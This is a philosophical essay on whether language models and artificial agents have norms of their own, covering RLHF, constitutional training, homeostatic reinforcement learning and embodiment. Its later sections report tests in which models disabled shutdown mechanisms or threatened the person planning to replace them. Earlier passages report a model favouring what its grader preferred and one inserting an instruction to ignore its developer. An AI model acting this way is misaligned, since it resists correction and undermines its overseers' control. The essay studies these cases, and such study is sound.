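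Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* reaches a more modest conclusion about a simpler kind of system. A word embedding is a vector that an algorithm assigns to a word based on the words that appear around it. Mallory uses a version of teleosemantics that, like Millikan's, focuses on what uses a representation. He classes embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's name for signals that both describe and direct. A bee's dance, for example, describes where nectar is and directs other bees to it. On Mallory's account, an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. The vector for "Warsaw" could therefore misrepresent how people use the word but not facts about Poland.

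Williams suggests an experiment to find out whether a larger model relies on the real pairs of countries and capitals or on how often the words occur together. Researchers would rearrange the model's internal states to match the real pairs more closely, and then separately to match the word frequencies. The two differ where people mention a country more often with another city than with its capital, as they may do with Australia and Sydney. The rearrangement that improves the model's performance more would show what the model was using.

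Researchers have to decide what counts as better performance before an experiment starts. The experiment can show how a model meets that standard, but the standard has to come from the model's history. In a study that Williams discusses, researchers pushed two models' internal states away from the true coordinates of a city, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. The researchers scored the answers by whether they were true. Williams objects that because the models had only been pre-trained, the answers should have been scored by how probable they were.

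### From probable text to approved answers

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model, training it further on a narrower task. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of responses, and developers use their preferences to train a second network, the reward model, to score responses. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well. If reviewers prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" because "Sydney" is false, the falsehood has helped change the model. Williams therefore thinks this kind of fine-tuning can give a model the task of answering truthfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière also treat fine-tuning as their most straightforward case. On this view, a fine-tuned model that still says "Warsaw" after the capital has moved is failing at its own task.

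*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* challenges this step, arguing that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. A reviewer who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the answer "Sydney". The rating always depends on what the reviewer believes, so the truth affects it only if the reviewer knows it.

What was true and what reviewers believed coincided in most training examples, as flies and small dark things did for the frog, so the rewards don't distinguish between them. Højmark and colleagues' experiments, in which a late version of o3 mostly did whatever its grader seemed to prefer, suggest the difference can matter in practice. One could reply that the developers asked reviewers to reward accuracy, so a reviewer who rewards "Sydney" has also made a mistake. This reply keeps truth as the standard, but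 it relies on the reviewers' own norms.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts this kind of dependence. It argues that if a language model refers to anything, its reference derives from people's dealings with the world, which their language records. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that don't match human concepts at all, because the pressures that selected them were so unlike those on people.

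Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that a model's words have no literal meanings because literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If they are right, the model's "Warsaw" is neither true nor false. But reviewers still read the outputs as meaningful and rate them accordingly, so fine-tuning could establish the slightly weaker standard of producing text that is true as its readers understand it.

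A model that is subject to such a standard may be unable to tell that it has fallen short. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes having content from being able to detect and repair new errors. A text-only model inherits many corrections that people made before its training, but it can't learn of the move to Kraków. If the courier company connects it to a news search, it may find the error and change its answer. Reynolds therefore attributes the ability to correct errors to the whole arrangement of model, tools and reviewers. The search tool lets this arrangement detect the mistake, but "Warsaw" was already a mistake before the company connected the tool.

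### Can any record show which rule a model has learned?

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan claims to have proved that nobody can know whether a model has learned a "misaligned" interpretation of its goals until after it misbehaves.

Suppose a model has refused to reveal customer data in a million tests. It may have learned never to reveal such data, but it would have given the same results if it had learned to refuse only until 1 January 2030, or until 2 January, or until somebody mentions a particular street. For every rule the designers want, infinitely many others fit the evidence equally well. Arvan concludes that misalignment is far more probable than alignment, however much evidence there is.

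Counting the rules doesn't show how probable they are. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a comparison with gravity. Everything observed so far fits infinitely many theories in which gravity stops working in some future year, but that is no reason to expect it to stop. According to the post, the comparison doesn't settle the matter, because learning algorithms can have complicated, unintended effects. It may therefore be unsafe to assume that a model has learned the simplest rule.

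The CoinRun agent learned a rule that nobody intended. But "run to the end of the level" is about as simple as "get the coin", and the researchers discovered it by moving the coin. The experiment is a good reason to worry about simple rules that happen to coincide with the intended one during training, but much less of a reason to worry about rules that depend on arbitrary dates.

Arvan's argument also concerns what a model will do, whereas a function in the historical sense is what the model is supposed to do. If the model starts revealing addresses in 2030, a selectionist can say that it is now failing, as a teacher can say of the pupil who adds 4 after reaching 1,000. Arvan could answer that "keep data private" and "keep data private until 2030" fit the same successes in training, so the training history doesn't settle which is the model's function. The selectionist then has to say that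 the date made no difference to the rewards, since the same refusal would have earned the same score on a later day. This reply is plausible for dates, but it helps less in deciding whether the function is to say what is true or what the reviewers believe, because those rewards did depend on the reviewers.

### One instruction by two routes

The courier company wants its customer service model never to reveal customer data. It can put the sentence "Never reveal customer data" in the system prompt or have developers use the sentence in training.

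Suppose a company's system prompt includes a sentence telling a language model not to give out people's addresses, and a customer asks for a neighbour's address. The model processes the sentence together with the question before it assigns probabilities to the next token. Suppose also that the model would give the address 40 times in 100 without the sentence and once in 100 with it. If the company deletes the sentence, the rate returns to 40 in 100 in the next conversation. The sentence has this effect because earlier training disposed the model to follow system prompts. A model with only pre-training might treat the sentence as the first line of a staff handbook and continue the text with another line.

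For the other route, *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes a method called Constitutional AI, in which people write a set of principles, or constitution. Suppose the company's sentence is one of them. The model first answers the customer's question and gives the address. It then receives the principle and an instruction to criticise and revise its answer, and writes a reply that withholds the address. Training adjusts the weights to make the revised reply more probable. In a second phase, developers train another model to judge replies by the constitution and use its judgements as the reward for further training. If this works, the model withholds the address even when nothing in its input mentions customer data.

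The sentence itself is unlikely to be the model's norm. It expresses a standard that the company holds, and it would express the same standard on a notice in the depot. Putting the sentence in the model's input doesn't make that standard the model's own, just as setting a thermostat to 20° doesn't make 20° the thermostat's own standard.

The trained disposition is a better candidate. If training rewarded the model for following system prompts in general, the disposition resembles the mechanism behind the bee's dance. Its function is to match the model's behaviour to whatever the prompt says, and the current prompt gives it the derived function of protecting customer data. A leak is then a failure by the standard of the model's own function as well as by the company's. But if the company changes the sentence to "Always confirm an address when a customer asks", withholding the address becomes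 the failure. The lasting norm is to do what the prompt says, and protecting privacy is a norm only while the prompt requires it.

Constitutional training can produce a disposition that is specifically about customer data. The company can't remove it by deleting a sentence, and would have to change the model's weights. In that one respect, it is more like the limits of Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell, which the modellers could move only by changing the cell, than like the thermostat's set point. (The cell's limits also followed from what it needed to survive, and the model needs nothing from customer data.)

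The text in a model's input doesn't always come from its designers. When a long task produces more text than a model can take in, some systems have the model write a summary and continue from that. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that occasionally included in these summaries an instruction to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found no sign that this earned more reward and suspected a bug. If the text in its input gave a model norms, this model would have accidentally acquired a norm of ignoring its developer when it continued from such a summary. It seems more sensible to ask whether training had disposed it to follow instructions in its summaries.

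### A price of 5 and a gain of 8

Baum and colleagues agree that a written rule can affect what a model does, but they say that how the model gets from the text to an action is part of its policy. By alignment training they mean any training after the first stage that rewards or penalises behaviour, including constitutional training. They argue that it changes the policy only through those rewards and penalties, and that a reward can represent a norm only as a penalty for breaking it, which a larger reward can outweigh. They conclude that alignment training can't teach the model the rule that the company wrote.

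Their example is an email agent that negotiates a deal for someone and must not disclose what is in her private messages. Suppose that training deducts 5 points for a disclosure and awards 8 for closing the deal, and that the deal will close only if the agent discloses something. Disclosure scores 8 − 5 = 3 points and silence scores 0, so training reinforces disclosure even though the breach was detected and fully penalised. Raising the penalty to 10 makes silence score higher for this deal, but disclosure would again score higher for a deal worth 12.

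Someone who takes confidentiality seriously doesn't do this calculation, because to her the profit from the deal is no reason at all to betray a confidence. Baum and colleagues, drawing on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz among others, hold that a norm excludes certain considerations, whereas a penalty only competes with them. A norm can still allow exceptions. If one of the messages reveals a threat to somebody's safety, passing it on may be right, though no amount of profit could justify doing so. A deduction of 5 points represents how much confidentiality counts, but not which reasons may override it.

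A reward is also less general than the norm. The rule forbids disclosure in every form, including quoting, paraphrasing and ways nobody has thought of yet, but training penalises only the disclosures that occurred in the episodes it scored.

Some methods try to keep the norm separate from the task. Safe RLHF, for example, treats harmlessness as a constraint and measures it separately. However, it enforces the constraint by adjusting a penalty until the model meets the constraint on average, and Baum and colleagues count this, too, as trading the norm off against the task. Designers could instead rank the norm strictly above the task, so that no number of points for a deal could make up for a disclosure, but this would fix the same order of priority in every context. In practice, methods that rank objectives this way also satisfy the higher one only within some tolerance.

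If the reward sets the standard, as it does on Butlin's account of goals, the agent that discloses for 8 points has succeeded. The company wrote "never", but training established a standard closer to "not for less than 5". Someone who thinks the norm lies in the trained disposition therefore can't work out the norm's content from the constitution alone.

Baum and colleagues assume that the trained agent chooses by weighing gains against penalties, but this is open to doubt. The reward function adds and subtracts points, but the resulting policy needn't do the same. Suppose that disclosure carries a 5-point penalty and no deal in training is worth more than 4 points. An agent that compares the two numbers keeps quiet, and so does an agent that never treats disclosure as an option. They earn the same, so the rewards don't favour either. If a deal worth 8 points turns up later, the first agent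 discloses and the second doesn't.

Baum and colleagues concede that something like a constraint might form inside the network, but answer that nothing in the training objective selects for it. This is a good reason for a company not to count on such a constraint, but it is weaker than their subtitle's claim that alignment training "Cannot Instill Norms". Natural selection also acts on a single quantity, the number of offspring, yet it produced some people who won't betray a friend for any amount of money. Baum and colleagues could reply that these people also learned their norms from other people, which is a second channel besides natural selection.

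They make an exception for supervised fine-tuning, whether it uses demonstrations or documents that explain the norms. This kind of training makes the good reply more probable and attaches no cost to a violation, so there is no price for a gain to outbid. The first phase of Constitutional AI works this way. The same principle can therefore reach a model without a price in one phase and with a price in the next. (Their separate argument that training can't show how a model behaves when nobody would notice a violation covers both phases.)

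The exception does not settle whether a model learns to exclude anything. A model that learns from a discreet person's replies might learn her reasons for refusing, or only which requests she refused. On Butlin's criterion, the model would also have acquired functions but no goal. Still, the explanations used in fine-tuning can include the distinction between the profit and the threat, which a penalty of 5 points leaves out.

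### What enactivists deny and what they grant

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model has no norms of its own, so neither the text nor the trained disposition contains them. They apply the three conditions for agency from the 2009 definition.

One argument is that a language model fails the individuality condition because people produce and maintain it, and its own activity doesn't directly affect it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the numerical input, the fixed operations that transform that input, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is processing.

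The lack of a metabolism isn't decisive, since Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a network of habits could be an individual if its habits sustained one another. Training gives a language model something like habits, but what the model does after training doesn't strengthen or weaken them. A person who is often indiscreet may lose the habit of discretion, whereas a trained model could reveal a thousand addresses and be exactly as disposed as before to withhold the next one. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Anything the model keeps from earlier work is likewise in text outside it.

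The argument that a language model fails the normativity condition has three parts. The model isn't at risk of running down, so no output is better for it than another. Its loss function comes from outside. It also doesn't detect its own failures, although it can often find errors in its earlier text when asked.

The last of these reasons is out of date, because a model with the right tools can now test and correct its own code without a further request. But this ability wouldn't give the model a norm of its own, since a thermostat also corrects errors. The outside origin of the loss function doesn't settle whose norm it is either, so the verdict depends mainly on precariousness. If the model leaks an address, the neighbour loses some privacy and the company may lose a customer, but the model loses nothing. A selectionist can agree with all of this and still call the leak a malfunction, just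 as a stopped heart in a jar still has the function of pumping.

Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models only partially fail the condition of interactional asymmetry, which requires an agent to be the active source of its interactions. A bare model only reacts to a prompt, but each token it produces becomes part of its next input. They write that models with added memory, planning and tools can influence their own later behaviour "by rewriting the landscape they roll through".

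They also reject the view that language models are mere statistical parrots. Pre-training on text in which people pursue their purposes makes a model's output "purpose-structured", and fine-tuning makes it "purpose-bound", meaning it generally stays within limits that people can recognise as appropriate. They call the model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. Unlike earlier machines, it can take a goal in ordinary language and partly judge whether a result fits it. A clerk and a model can perform the same task of refusing to give out an address, but on this view only the clerk's refusal is an action, because only she cares whether it succeeds.

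Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that on a different theory of mind, in which having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is difficult to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents. Teleosemantics requires only a history in which outputs within set limits were rewarded and others weren't. Barandiaran and Almendros use roughly this history to explain why the model is purpose-bound, but they treat the result as conformity to other people's norms. A selectionist would say that the history gives the model a function, but can't show from the history alone that the model cares about performing it.

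## Artificial agents built with something to lose

A language model loses nothing when it reveals somebody's address. Engineers and modellers have tried to build machines that do have something to lose, by giving them internal variables that must stay within limits, bodies that wear out, or habits that fade without exercise. In each case, it is unclear whether the machine has a norm of its own or only another target that its designers call survival.

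### Machines that rewire themselves

W. Ross Ashby, whose scheme of essential variables informs much of this work, built such a machine in the late 1940s. His homeostat had four connected units. Each had a needle that could swing to either side, and the position of each needle affected the currents that moved the others. While all the needles stayed near the middle, the connections stayed as they were. If one swung too far, a switch in its unit moved to a new setting, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. If that didn't bring the needle back, the switch moved again. Eventually, the machine usually found settings that kept all four needles near the middle. If someone then reversed one of the connections, it searched again until it was stable.

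Froese and Ziemke regard Ashby's work as early evidence that behaviour can look intelligent without an equally intelligent mechanism behind it. The homeostat kept changing its connections until the needles came back within limits that Ashby had chosen, without any model of what had gone wrong.

Ashby's idea may also explain how people get used to goggles that distort their vision. The goggles upset several internal systems, which readjust until they are stable again, and by then the wearer can get about. In 2000, Di Paolo tested this explanation on a simulated robot with a light sensor on each side. The robot had to approach a series of lights that appeared one at a time in different places. Artificial neurons controlled the robot, and if a neuron fired too fast or too slowly, a rule changed the strength of the connections leading into it.

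Di Paolo produced the controllers with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly keeps the best-scoring candidates and varies them. Candidates scored well if they reached the lights and kept their neurons firing within the limits.

He then swapped the left and right sensors, so the robots turned away from the light. This pushed some neurons outside their limits, and their connections began to change. Some of the robots eventually approached the lights again, although they had not evolved to handle swapped sensors. They also recovered from several other new disruptions.

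The firing rates in these robots depended on reaching the light only because the evolutionary algorithm happened to link the two. The light itself did nothing for the neurons, whereas sugar sustains a bacterium, so the robots did not need light as a bacterium needs sugar. Froese and Ziemke point out that evolution could equally well produce a controller whose neurons return to within their limits while the robot keeps fleeing the light, and by the standard of those limits nothing would be wrong. Designers can make this less likely, but Froese and Ziemke think no designer can ever rule it out while imposing the limits from outside.

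### What Froese and Ziemke wanted instead

Froese and Ziemke proposed two design principles for researchers who want a machine's goals to be its own. First, the system must generate its own identity at some level of description. Second, it must actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint, a condition it has to meet to continue. Di Paolo's robots don't satisfy the first principle, and they satisfy a weak version of the second because they regulate themselves by limits that somebody else set.

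A thought experiment shows why the first principle matters. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart imagined a robot that moves about on a table and has to avoid both standing still and falling off the edge. They counted it as cognitive as long as it acted on what it sensed to meet these conditions. Froese and Ziemke add a third condition, that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot would stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, but crossing matters only to the experimenter. Writing the condition into the robot's program wouldn't change that, and neither would adding an input called "hunger" or "thirst", as some researchers had done.

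Falling off the table seems different because the fall might smash the robot, but even a breakable robot does not have to keep itself running to continue existing. Froese and Ziemke observe that a robot remains the same system whether it is on or off, whereas a living thing that stops its operations is no longer a living thing.

The hardest case Froese and Ziemke discuss is EcoBot-II, a robot that gets its electricity from microbes that digest unrefined biomass. If it could gather enough biomass to keep itself supplied, its foraging would feed the microbes that power its foraging. This would be more precarious than charging at a socket, because the microbes can die. Froese and Ziemke still say that the need for biomass is imposed on the robot from outside, and they agree with its makers that EcoBot-II is a partnership between a robot and some microbes. The microbes maintain themselves, but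 the wheels and circuits don't depend on anything the robot does. The two also suggest, however, that foraging and energy production might form a unity of their own if one considered only those processes and not the hardware. This is why their first principle includes the words "at some level of description".

Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the hard problem of enactive AI. This principle seems to rule out the usual ways of making robots. An engineer who designs a robot directly also decides what the robot is, and an evolutionary algorithm can only compare candidates that already have identities. They conclude that designers should instead create conditions in which an agent forms itself, without influencing it directly.

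That last demand is stronger than their argument supports. A chemist who built a bacterium molecule by molecule would have designed every part of it, but once it was running it would need sugar like any other bacterium. Froese and Ziemke's argument requires that the system maint itself now, and a rule about how designers should proceed is at best a guide to achieving this.

They also give a practical reason for the first principle. A mechanism that keeps a few variables within limits protects only those variables, and nothing protects the mechanism itself. A self-producing system keeps its whole organisation stable, including whatever does the regulating.

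### Reward as the relief of a need

Reinforcement learning offers a more flexible way to give a machine needs. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) sets out to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. Its theory derives reward from the animal's internal state, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes reward as given. The same food can therefore be worth more at one time than at another.

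They describe the internal state H by a list of variables, such as glucose level and body temperature. Each variable h has a set point h*, its ideal value. The animal's drive, D, measures how far its state is from the set points:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

An outcome, such as a meal, changes the state by K. The reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The exponents n and m determine how steeply drive rises with distance. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, because the theory then fits several facts about animals. If n is 4, m is 2 and food is the only variable, the drive is the square of the shortfall. An agent six units short has a drive of 36. Three units of food reduce the drive to 9, so they are worth 27. For an agent only three units short, the same food reduces the drive from 9 to 0, so it is worth 9.

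| State before the agent eats three units | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six units short of food | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| Three units short of food | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| At the set point | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Six units short of both food and water | 50.9 | 37.1 | 13.8 |

The third row shows that eating too much counts as a punishment. In the last row, thirst roughly halves the value of the food, which fits the observation that one need can make an animal less interested in relieving another.

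An agent that learns from these rewards can act before it has a need. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive signal. The alcohol lowered their body temperature, but over eight days the drop disappeared. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. They had apparently learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents learned to do the same when they were rewarded for reducing their drive. A thermostat can't do this because it responds only after the room has cooled.

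Keramati and Gutkin also prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are equivalent, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Without that condition, the proof fails because a later fall in drive cancels any earlier rise. An agent that is six units short can eat three units and then another three, for a total reward of 27 + 9 = 36. Or it can wander off until it is ten units short and then eat ten, for −64 + 100 = 36. If the second step counts for only nine-tenths as much, the first route earns 35.1 and the second 26, so the agent eats at once.

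An animal might not have survived the second route, but the formula for drive doesn't specify a point at which the agent dies. A modeller who wants the agent to be able to die has to add a separate limit, and the agent then dies because the simulation stops it.

A designer who applies the theory to a machine also has to choose the set points. Suppose an engineer gives a delivery robot's battery a set point of 80 per cent, and the robot charges from 50 per cent to 60. With the same exponents, the drive falls from 900 to 400, for a reward of 500. If she changes the set point to 30 per cent but leaves the battery as it is, the same charge raises the drive from 400 to 900, for a reward of −500, and the robot will learn to run its battery down.

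An animal's set points still seem to be its own even though evolution shaped them, so the objection isn't simply that someone chose the number. The difference is that an animal can't flourish at just any set point. A mammal whose brain began to defend a body temperature of 20° would die, however well it maintained that temperature. An engineer could choose the charge level that makes the battery last longest. The set point would then reflect a fact about the battery, but a longer-lasting battery would still be good only for the company that pays for it.

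Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, extends this approach to artificial agents in general. Interoception is the sensing of one's own internal state. On his account, a temperature reading that only appears on a technician's screen is mere telemetry. It becomes interoceptive when it belongs to a system that compares it with a preferred range and uses it to choose actions, to anticipate and to explore. The variables could include energy, heat, strain on the motors and the agent's uncertainty. One way to use them is to subtract a cost from the reward for the task:

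reward = task reward − λ × cost of leaving the preferred ranges

The number λ determines how much internal stability counts. A large enough task reward will still outweigh a serious internal breakdown unless the penalty for instability can grow without limit, although Candia-Rivera suggests that λ may prevent this. If a delivery earns 10 points, ruining the motor carries a penalty of 4 and λ is 2, the robot gains 2 points by doing both. A large enough reward could also outweigh confidentiality for Baum and colleagues' email agent.

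The designer also decides whether an agent becomes more cautious or explores more as its condition worsens. Candia-Rivera describes settings for both, and the formula doesn't favour either. Both patterns occur in animals, and both can make sense. A robot with a weak battery might do well to stay near a known charger or to look for a closer one.

None of this refutes Candia-Rivera, because he doesn't claim that such machines have concerns. He says that their objectives are imposed by design, and he uses "meaning" for a kind of relevance that engineers build in. He wants to make machines more robust and adaptable, and an imposed target may be enough for that.

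### Bodies that can wear out

In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot could register damage to its own body and act to protect it. They suggested that regulating a vulnerable body might give the machine something like feelings, and with them a reason to care about what it does.

A programmer can give a variable called "damage" any value, and building robots with soft bodies seems to help with this problem. A tear in a robot's skin may let in water or weaken a hand's grip whether or not anyone has written a rule about it. The tear doesn't settle whether the damage is bad for the robot or only for its owner, since a rubber glove can tear too.

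Damasio also co-wrote *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), which tries to define such conditions exactly. The paper starts from the fact that a physical agent is part of its own environment, so its surroundings can change its sensors, its motors and the policy by which it acts. In most simulations, by contrast, the surroundings affect the agent only through what it observes and learns.

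They define a terminal state as one from which the agent can't reach any other state. An agent is mortal if it faces such states and would drift towards them unless it acted to avoid them. Its integrity is its ability to avoid them, which it loses once it is bound to end up in one. Cells in the terminal region of Barandiaran and Egbert's model, for example, have lost their integrity because they are still alive but bound to die. Health is the likelihood that an agent will keep its integrity for a given time, and vulnerability is the extent to which changes to its sensors, motors or policy make a terminal state more likely.

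Whether the delivery robot is mortal depends on what counts as a terminal state. The robot can't do anything when its battery is flat, but it recovers when someone plugs it in. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that an agent doesn't recover from a terminal state through an external reset, which would mean that a flat battery isn't terminal. But they also say that a state can be terminal from the agent's own perspective even if outsiders could restore parts of the system, and on that reading the robot dies when its battery goes flat.

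The second reading has some merit. A patient whose heart has stopped can't help herself, and she isn't immortal just because a doctor may revive her. However, the doctor has only a few minutes, because her cells are deteriorating without blood, whereas the robot can be left on a shelf for a year. Precariousness, in the enactivist sense, concerns this deterioration, but the definition of mortality doesn't require the agent's own parts to deteriorate. A simulated agent with an energy counter that falls at every step would be mortal if the simulation stopped permanently when the counter reached zero.

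Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest ways to build such simulations. A researcher could blur an agent's vision as a damage counter rises, weaken its motors when it is low on energy, or let something in the environment alter its policy directly. These methods are useful for testing how agents cope with damage. But each is another rule that the researcher writes, and the agent can suffer only the kinds of damage those rules specify.

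They report no experiment of their own but discuss several by others. In one, simulated agents maximise the variety of their future actions and states. A dead agent has no such variety, so these agents avoid death without any reward for surviving. They go straight to food when their energy is low and roam when it isn't. This shows that a tendency to stay alive can follow from another objective, though the modellers still supplied that objective.

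Another experiment bears on their claim that vulnerable agents may come to care for one another. Two agents each had to satisfy their own needs to survive. An agent that could only observe its partner's state didn't help. It helped only when its own drive included the partner's distance from its set points. Christov-Moore and colleagues take this to support the idea that care comes from extending the boundaries of the self. The result could just as well count against the idea that shared vulnerability produces care, because both agents were vulnerable from the start, and the help came when the experimenters made one agent's need part of the other's reward.

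They acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down, but they think powerful agents with no stake in the world could be more dangerous.

### Habits that last only while a robot keeps them up

Building a machine that makes its own body has proved hard. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) describes an alternative, first proposed by Di Paolo, based on self-maintaining behaviour instead of metabolism. Even a robot that isn't alive could have habits that persist because it keeps repeating them.

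*Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) compares habits to a trail across a meadow. People prefer to walk where the grass is short, and their walking keeps it short. If they stop coming, the grass grows back and the trail disappears.

In their model, a record of how a simulated robot has moved plays the part of the grass. Suppose the robot has one light sensor and one motor. Its state at any moment is a pair of numbers, the sensor reading and the motor speed, that can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. As the robot moves, the program adds nodes to the sheet. Each node records a point the state passed through, how fast and in what direction the state was changing there, and a weight. When the state comes near that point again, the node pushes the motor to change as it did before, and nodes with larger weights push harder.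 A node's weight fades with time and grows when the state passes close by.

Most movements therefore leave only a temporary trace. But suppose the robot sways back and forth in front of a lamp, and each sway returns it to its starting readings. It then passes the same nodes each time and renews their weight, and the nodes keep it swaying. If someone takes the lamp away, the same movements no longer produce the same readings. The robot stops returning to those nodes, they fade, and the habit may be lost even if the lamp comes back later.

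Egbert and Barandiaran tested the model with a simulated robot in one-dimensional and two-dimensional environments. They showed that they could imprint a habit on the robot, and that habits could also form, persist and develop without imprinting. In this model, only repetition strengthens a pattern. It has no reward function, unlike most earlier models of habit, in which a separate signal strengthens whatever behaviour had good results.

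Four years later, Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, applied the 2009 definition of agency to this kind of simulation. He concluded that certain structures in it qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. Each structure is a pattern of activity that runs through the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings, so the candidate for agency is the pattern rather than the robot.

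The verdict is favourable on individuality and partly favourable on the rest. Egbert then compared how these structures adapt with how bacteria do, both those whose metabolism influences their swimming and those whose swimming is independent of metabolism, as it is in Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell. A habit that regulates itself in response to its own decline would have a better claim to be an agent than one that just happens to recover.

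Even if the answer is yes, the approach faces a further difficulty, because a norm that belongs to one habit is not yet a norm of the agent who has it. *The Problem of Meaning* mentions smoking as an example of a habit. A smoker's habit continues as long as she keeps smoking, so another cigarette is a success by the habit's standard, though it may well be a failure by hers.

Enactivists answer by appealing to whole networks of habits. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* sets out the view that habits form complex ecologies and that preserving them guides much of what a person perceives and does. If giving up smoking would save the rest of a smoker's way of life, her network of habits could favour giving up. Existing models are far from this. Critics have found them too minimal to explain intelligent behaviour, and *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map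 Network* presents a newer controller intended to support richer behaviour.

The programmer chose how habits form and fade, but not which ones would form or which surroundings would sustain them. One could also object that the programmer wrote the rule that makes the weights fade, and could delete it so that the habits last forever. But that would change what the habits are, just as removing decay from the simulated cell would change the cell.

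In one respect, habits may be easier to build than cells. A simulated metabolism doesn't turn real food into membrane, but if an engineer installed Egbert and Barandiaran's controller in a physical robot, the robot really would sway in front of a lamp, and would stop if the pattern lapsed. Froese and Ziemke report that enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of a self-maintaining system can itself be one. The case that it can seems stronger for patterns of control, which computers can actually produce, than for chemistry.

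### Deletion and shutdown

Some machines that nobody designed to be vulnerable may also seem to have something at stake. Suppose developers train ten versions of a language model, test them and delete the five with the lowest scores. Each version then seems to need a high score to survive.

A version's survival does depend on its score, but only because the developers have made a rule to delete the losing versions. A model's weights are a file that doesn't deteriorate when the model stops answering questions and isn't repaired by a good answer. If the developers forgot to delete the losing versions, those would last as long as the winners. The score is therefore like the requirement to stay on the left half of the table, except that the experimenter now removes robots that break it.

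An owner might threaten to have a kitten put down unless it learns a trick. The trick is as arbitrary as any test score, and the threat comes entirely from the owner. Yet the kitten has something to lose because it was already keeping itself alive before the owner made any rule, which is why the threat has force. Deleting the model would interrupt no such activity.

A selectionist can give deletion a more important role. If developers repeatedly delete the versions that answer inaccurately and copy the rest, answering accurately may become a function of the later versions, whether or not they have anything to lose.

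The other case is how models behave when someone is about to switch them off. In several tests since 2024, language models working on a task have disabled a shutdown mechanism or, in a fictional office, threatened the person who planned to replace them. The tests were artificial, and results varied widely between models and instructions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that the models in one widely discussed test had been told to finish a set of problems and had no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt them. Clearer instructions to comply removed most of the resistance, though some models still sometimes resisted.

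In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) explains such behaviour as a side effect of pursuing a goal. A system can't finish its task if it is switched off, so almost any task gives it some reason to stay on. A chess program whose only goal was to win would have this reason during a game, even without a drive to survive.

The evidence about motives is mixed. Chin mentions tests in which models resisted more when they learned that they would never run again, which might suggest that they were trying to preserve themselves. But Thorstad cites other tests in which three leading models stopped resisting when they learned that a more capable system would replace them. That fits Chin's explanation fairly well, since a model trying to complete a task has less reason to resist a better replacement.

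Chin's account reverses the enactivist order of explanation. For Jonas and his successors, a bacterium has goals because it has to keep itself going, whereas for Chin, the system tries to keep going because it has a goal that came from somewhere else. Even if developers trained a model to stay on for its own sake, staying on would only be the target they had given it. The model would be sensitive to shutdown, as a thermostat is sensitive to cold, but this wouldn't show that shutdown was bad for it.

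To make such a system precarious, its makers would have to ensure that it deteriorates when it does nothing. For example, a model's weights could drift at random, so that it gradually lost its abilities unless it kept retraining itself. If choosing good retraining material took several of those abilities, and each would fade without the others, the model's dispositions would depend on one another and on what it did, as habits in a network are supposed to. The model would still need people to supply electricity and replace broken machines, but a kitten also depends on its mother for milk. It could get better or worse at maintaining itself without its developers having set it a score. The resulting norms would concern retraining, however, so they would cover keeping a customer's address private only if leaking it made the model worse at maintaining itself.

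## Whether a norm that came from outside can become the agent's own

Critics often conclude that a machine's norms can't be its own because people wrote its reward function or system prompt, or chose its set points. In 1987 Daniel Dennett argued that by the same reasoning people's purposes wouldn't be their own, because people didn't give themselves those purposes either.

### A robot that guards a sleeper until 2401

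Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Your children will be long dead by then, and your later descendants may not care about you. You could install the capsule at a site with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can move about, find energy and avoid danger.

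You can't give the robot orders while you are unconscious, so it has to set goals for itself. It may have to compete for fuel with other people's robots, or work out whether an alliance with them would help. Some of its projects may take a century, and some may turn out badly for you. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you and serve a different cause.

Dennett's argument goes roughly like this:

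1. You built the robot for one purpose, but it forms many goals that you never considered.
2. Critics say that these goals aren't really the robot's, because they all derive from your purpose.
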